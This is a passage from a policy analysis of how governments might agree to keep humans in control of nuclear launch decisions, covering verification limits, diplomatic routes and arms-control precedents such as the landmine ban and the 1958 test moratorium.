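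The closest precedent for a rule on launch software is the promise Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made in January 1994 to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. A missile's target is mostly a computer setting, so neither side could check whether the other had kept the promise, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise improved relations with little sacrifice by either side, but it offered almost no protection in a crisis.

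The P5 said in January 2022 that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or any other state. The following month Russia invaded Ukraine and announced a higher level of readiness for its nuclear forces. Outsiders could not tell whether the promise still held, and they would be just as unable to check a pledge not to switch on automatic launch.

Inspection rights do not guarantee inspections either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no party has ever used this power.

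### Would a government want to cheat?

Soviet generals had something to gain by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, because secret weapons could still have killed an enemy's population. The benefits of secretly automating nuclear launch are less obvious. The system cannot intimidate an enemy who doesn't know about it, and a malfunction could destroy the country that built it. McGuire describes the downside of leaving the first decision to a president as "a very stressful few minutes", and thinks that removing the president would add substantial risk for little benefit.

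This is a good reason to expect most governments to keep a promise about the launch decision without inspections. It is a weaker reason for governments that fear an enemy could kill their leaders. Soviet officials did not advertise Perimeter to the West, so they evidently saw some value in it besides intimidation. McGuire believes the Russians wanted an automated system because they didn't trust their own people to use the weapons. He thinks such a system might be preferable for Russia if an enemy killed its leadership.

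If he is right, a leader who wants control over their own weapons may sometimes prefer a machine, expecting it to be more obedient than an officer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that every nuclear power would respect the limit.

A government that objects to automating launch decisions on practical grounds could change its view as the technology improves. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. He said his forces had not yet fully studied AI even for some routine tasks.

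A state might also comply for decades and switch on an automatic mode only when it expected an attack, leaving other governments no time to respond. A treaty should therefore ban building such a mode as well as using it. An officer could change a software setting in seconds, but if the necessary connection did not exist, engineers might need weeks to install and test it. That delay would matter even if no outsider could see the work.

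Governments are less likely to observe wider limits on AI out of self-interest. They have military reasons to want software that ranks strike options or finds targets, and other countries would struggle to detect it. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, even a very large penalty may not deter cheating if the chance of detection is close to zero.

A government would usually want to correct its own accidental violations, such as officers approving false warnings out of habit or a forgotten connection between a planning tool and the launch network. National audits could find such faults without giving foreign inspectors access to military secrets.

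## Which routes to an agreement are open?

Governments could reach a rule on nuclear launch in at least seven ways, but none has a timetable that ends in a treaty. A short written promise by the United States and China, or by all of the P5, would probably be easiest to get, but it would not normally be legally binding. The UN Security Council could bind all nine nuclear-armed states with a single resolution, but any of the P5 could veto it.

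| Route | Who must agree | Whom it would bind | What blocks it now | Next dated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint P5 statement | All five | Nobody legally | No shared wording | None announced |
| Written US–China text | Two governments | Those two, if they make it binding, and any state that joins | No agreed text or mandate to negotiate one | Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, December 2026 |
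| Three-power nuclear dialogue | United States, China, Russia | Nobody so far | No agenda or format; a dispute over China's arsenal | None announced |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no P5 veto | Every UN member, if the Council makes it binding | American and Russian opposition | None announced |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty decision | All parties, by consensus | The P5, politically | Three failed conferences in a row | None announced; next review around 2031 |
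| Nuclear clause in the GGE's instrument | 128 parties, by consensus | States that join, if it becomes a treaty | The convention covers conventional weapons | Expert work in 2027; advice on legal form in 2028 |
| Treaty among willing states | Only the states that want it | Only the states that join | Nuclear-armed states would probably stay out | None announced |

### Promises among nuclear-armed states

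A joint P5 statement would require little new policy. Su and colleagues describe human control over nuclear decisions as an "implicit norm" among the five, although they have never declared it together. The sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima is the obvious starting point, because China has accepted it and the three Western governments have promised more than it contains. Russia might not agree, because it argues that nobody has defined human control. The five could use Russia's phrase about people's "decisive role", but a statement that vague would add little to what each government has already said.

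A written US–China text would cover only two arsenals. Its advantage is that both governments would have to accept the same wording, which they have not done for either the Lima sentence or the Shenzhen understanding. They could also let other states sign it later. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged Trump in May 2026 to reaffirm human control and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could handle the details.

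An agreement could take the form of rules of conduct. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without having to limit or count anything. A US–China agreement could similarly list things that neither side's software may do, such as issue a launch order.

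The two countries have set up a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It is not designed to produce such a text. Trump told reporters in September that because the United States was ahead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", CBS News reported.

Some experts also think the talks should avoid formal commitments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the maritime safety talks the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises Chris McGuire for treating the dialogue like an arms-control negotiation. But McGuire wants limits on AI development, which a rule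 on nuclear launch would not affect. The two leaders could therefore agree on a sentence about nuclear launch and keep the rest of the dialogue technical.

The United States, China and Russia together hold more than 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, so if the dialogue they promised in Shenzhen took up AI, it would cover most of the danger. The declaration set no negotiating format and did not commit them to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level, The Korea Times reported.

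The main dispute among the three is over warhead numbers. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. A launch rule would avoid this dispute because it would apply equally to small and large arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* describes Xi's proposal at the summit for a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, and a launch rule might fit into that. But if Trump uses the dialogue mainly to press China on warhead numbers, Beijing may lose interest in it altogether.

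### Routes through the UN and existing treaties

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, including the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5. Its resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. That resolution was aimed mostly at the conduct of others, whereas a launch rule would require the P5 to legislate for their own arsenals. The United States and Russia both voted against even the non-binding resolution 80/23.

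A precedent from April 1995 looks more useful. Each of the P5 issued its own statement promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's promise was unconditional, while the other four included exceptions. The Security Council then took note of all five in resolution 984 without requiring them to match. It could do the same with promises of human control, and India and Pakistan could submit statements of their own. Su and colleagues also suggest that the Council endorse a declaration on AI. This would make the promises more awkward for governments to drop, though it would not make them law.

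The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a difficult route because its review conferences need the consent of nearly every country and still leave out four nuclear-armed states. The 11th conference failed in May 2026, which Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes to a deadlock over Iran. By the last day the draft said only that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons, and delegates had still not agreed on that sentence, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

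Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Supporters of a rule on AI in launch decisions could try to keep those disputes from blocking it by proposing it as a separate decision. In 1995 the parties failed to agree on a final review document but adopted several separate decisions, including one that extended the treaty indefinitely. A separate decision on AI would still need consensus.

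The GGE is the only one of these bodies with a mandate to draft an instrument by a set date, but it is the least suitable for a nuclear rule because its subject is conventional weapons. The experts might still agree on a more modest clause, stating that nothing in their instrument implies that states may automate nuclear launch. The clause would not prohibit anything, but it would stop a government from arguing that the instrument allows automated launch because it doesn't mention it.

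### Treaties made without the major powers

Infocom, a Greek news site, reported that after the Geneva conference in November, some observers and former military officials said states should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus rule. Willing states have used such a process three times since the 1990s.

The landmine ban began after the parties to the same convention agreed in May 1996 only to tighten their restrictions on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take part fully, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late, asked for exceptions, including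 one for Korea, and left when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

There is some evidence that the ban influenced the United States anyway. American forces have used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. But Congress had halted exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't explain all of this restraint. In November 2024 President Biden approved supplying such mines to Ukraine, where Russia has used them on a huge scale. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty.

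States negotiated the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, in much the same way. In November 2006 the convention's parties could not agree to negotiate on them, so Norway started its own process. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the text, but the same six military powers stayed out.

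The American response was again uneven. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to use only the most reliable cluster munitions after 2018, and in 2016 the last American manufacturer, Textron, said it would stop making cluster munitions, partly because of the political climate. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the war.

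Both cases suggest that disapproval affects a government most when it has little need for the weapon, and much less when a war is going badly. This is worrying for a launch rule, which would matter most in a severe crisis.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty worked through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. Governments first held three conferences, in 2013 and 2014, on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start talks, and in July 2017, after four weeks of negotiation, 122 states adopted the treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and none has since given up its weapons. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but there is no good evidence that any of the nine states has changed how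 it would use its weapons.

### What a launch treaty without nuclear-armed states could do

A launch treaty would depend even more than the landmine ban did on the countries that stay outside it. Countries that joined the landmine ban had mines to give up, and together they have destroyed more than 50 million, but a country without nuclear weapons has no launch system to automate. Under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If 180 countries promised never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons and the nine nuclear-armed states refused, the treaty would not bind any country that has nuclear weapons to launch.

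No government is known to have proposed such a treaty, so the best ideas about how to reach one come from people who support similar treaties. After the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons failed to open treaty negotiations in 2021, a campaigner for Stop Killer Robots called the talks a dead end. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* described the alternative, in which willing states agree first and then put pressure on the rest. It said this approach had largely worked with landmines, a claim that was easier to defend before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

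A treaty could also put practical pressure on some nuclear-armed states, because they depend on equipment in other countries. Australia hosts a ground station that relays American missile-warning data, and Denmark allows an American early-warning radar in Greenland. The treaty could forbid its members to host any part of a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically. Australia might accept such a ban, since it voted for resolution 80/23. But it would be very reluctant to use the treaty against its most important ally, and the ban would not cover equipment on the nuclear-armed states' own territory.

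Supporters could also design the treaty so that nuclear-armed states can join part of it. Latin American governments, none of which had nuclear weapons, did this in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They added a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone. Britain, the United States, France, China and the Soviet Union had all ratified it by 1979.

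The P5 have been less willing elsewhere. They objected to the terms of a similar protocol for Southeast Asia, so none of them signed it for almost three decades. A launch protocol would have a better chance if it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, since none of the P5 openly wants to automate that. But Britain and France voted against resolution 80/23 despite their own promises, so they might also refuse a protocol written by others.

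Drafters could instead have the treaty take effect only once the nuclear-armed states ratify it, so that nobody could call it empty, but then it might never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

### From a testing moratorium to a treaty

The best-known nuclear promise to become law was a promise to stop test explosions. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. They finished their planned tests first, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped for almost three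 years.

Nothing obliged them to continue the moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not do so. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. By the end of October it had exploded the most powerful bomb in history. Soviet engineers must have been preparing for months during the moratorium.

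The Partial Test Ban Treaty came two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Negotiators had been stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators left out underground tests and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. More than 100 other states joined.

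France and China stayed out of this treaty too, but France held its last atmospheric test in 1974 and China in 1980. Protests, lawsuits and better techniques for testing underground probably influenced them as much as the treaty did.

Supporters of a launch rule could take some encouragement from this. The moratorium collapsed, but it had shown that the three powers could go years without testing, and it kept their experts talking. The negotiators succeeded by settling for a narrower ban, and a launch treaty could similarly cover only the launch decision and leave warning software for later.

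The comparison fails because violations of a launch treaty would be harder to detect. The negotiators left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect, whereas they could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the country by its fallout. Limiting a launch treaty to the decision would make it easier to define but no easier to check, because an automatic launch system produces no similar evidence that other countries could detect.

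There is also much less public pressure. In the 1950s scientists found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth, which gave parents a personal reason to want the tests to stop. Automated launch has harmed nobody yet. A launch rule should be easier to agree on in one respect, because generals wanted to test new bombs but few are known to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

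A later precedent is the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev pledge, which Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping to create the conditions for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, and for START I in 1991. But American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva when Reagan and Gorbachev made the pledge, while the Shenzhen declaration was made without such talks under way.

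### What researchers would do first

Three groups of researchers have proposed where governments should start, and none of them would start with a treaty.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals for the Washington summit, according to The Straits Times. Tianjiao Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command network. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

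An earlier paper from the same dialogue, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, includes replies from other participants. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants the two countries to add to the Lima sentence a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. He also suggests that they promise not to fake official messages with AI and agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text is genuine. Otherwise, a hotline could spread false information in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would begin with red lines and practical trust-building, which he thinks could lay the groundwork for binding arrangements over time.

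Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) want governments to be more specific about human control before they formalise it. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) propose that states work out how much control each function needs and then set red lines. In a later report, Su and colleagues conclude that a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is not realistic at present. They suggest developing ideas in existing forums, such as the REAIM summits, which resume in April 2027, and then taking them to the P5 or a UN expert group. They also suggest a UN study to seek all governments' views.

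Su and colleagues name one possible early prohibition, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because a government could otherwise call its system conventional. They present the ban as an easy goal, since no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in service. But Russia is developing Poseidon, and many armed forces want autonomous conventional weapons, so the wider ban would be much harder to agree on than a rule about the launch decision.

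In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin proposes starting with steps that need few partners. Each nuclear-armed state would review its own safeguards and agree on crisis procedures with its main rival. The P5 would then draw up a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. He thinks treaty negotiations could take place at the same time. His model for the early steps is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance.

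National reviews are the most sensible first step, because a government can start one immediately and benefit even if its rivals do nothing. The US–China red lines would reassure other countries more, but they depend on a relationship that could soon worsen, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. All three plans lack a date or condition for moving from voluntary steps to binding ones. In 1958, the three nuclear-testing powers at least opened treaty negotiations on the day their moratorium was due to begin.
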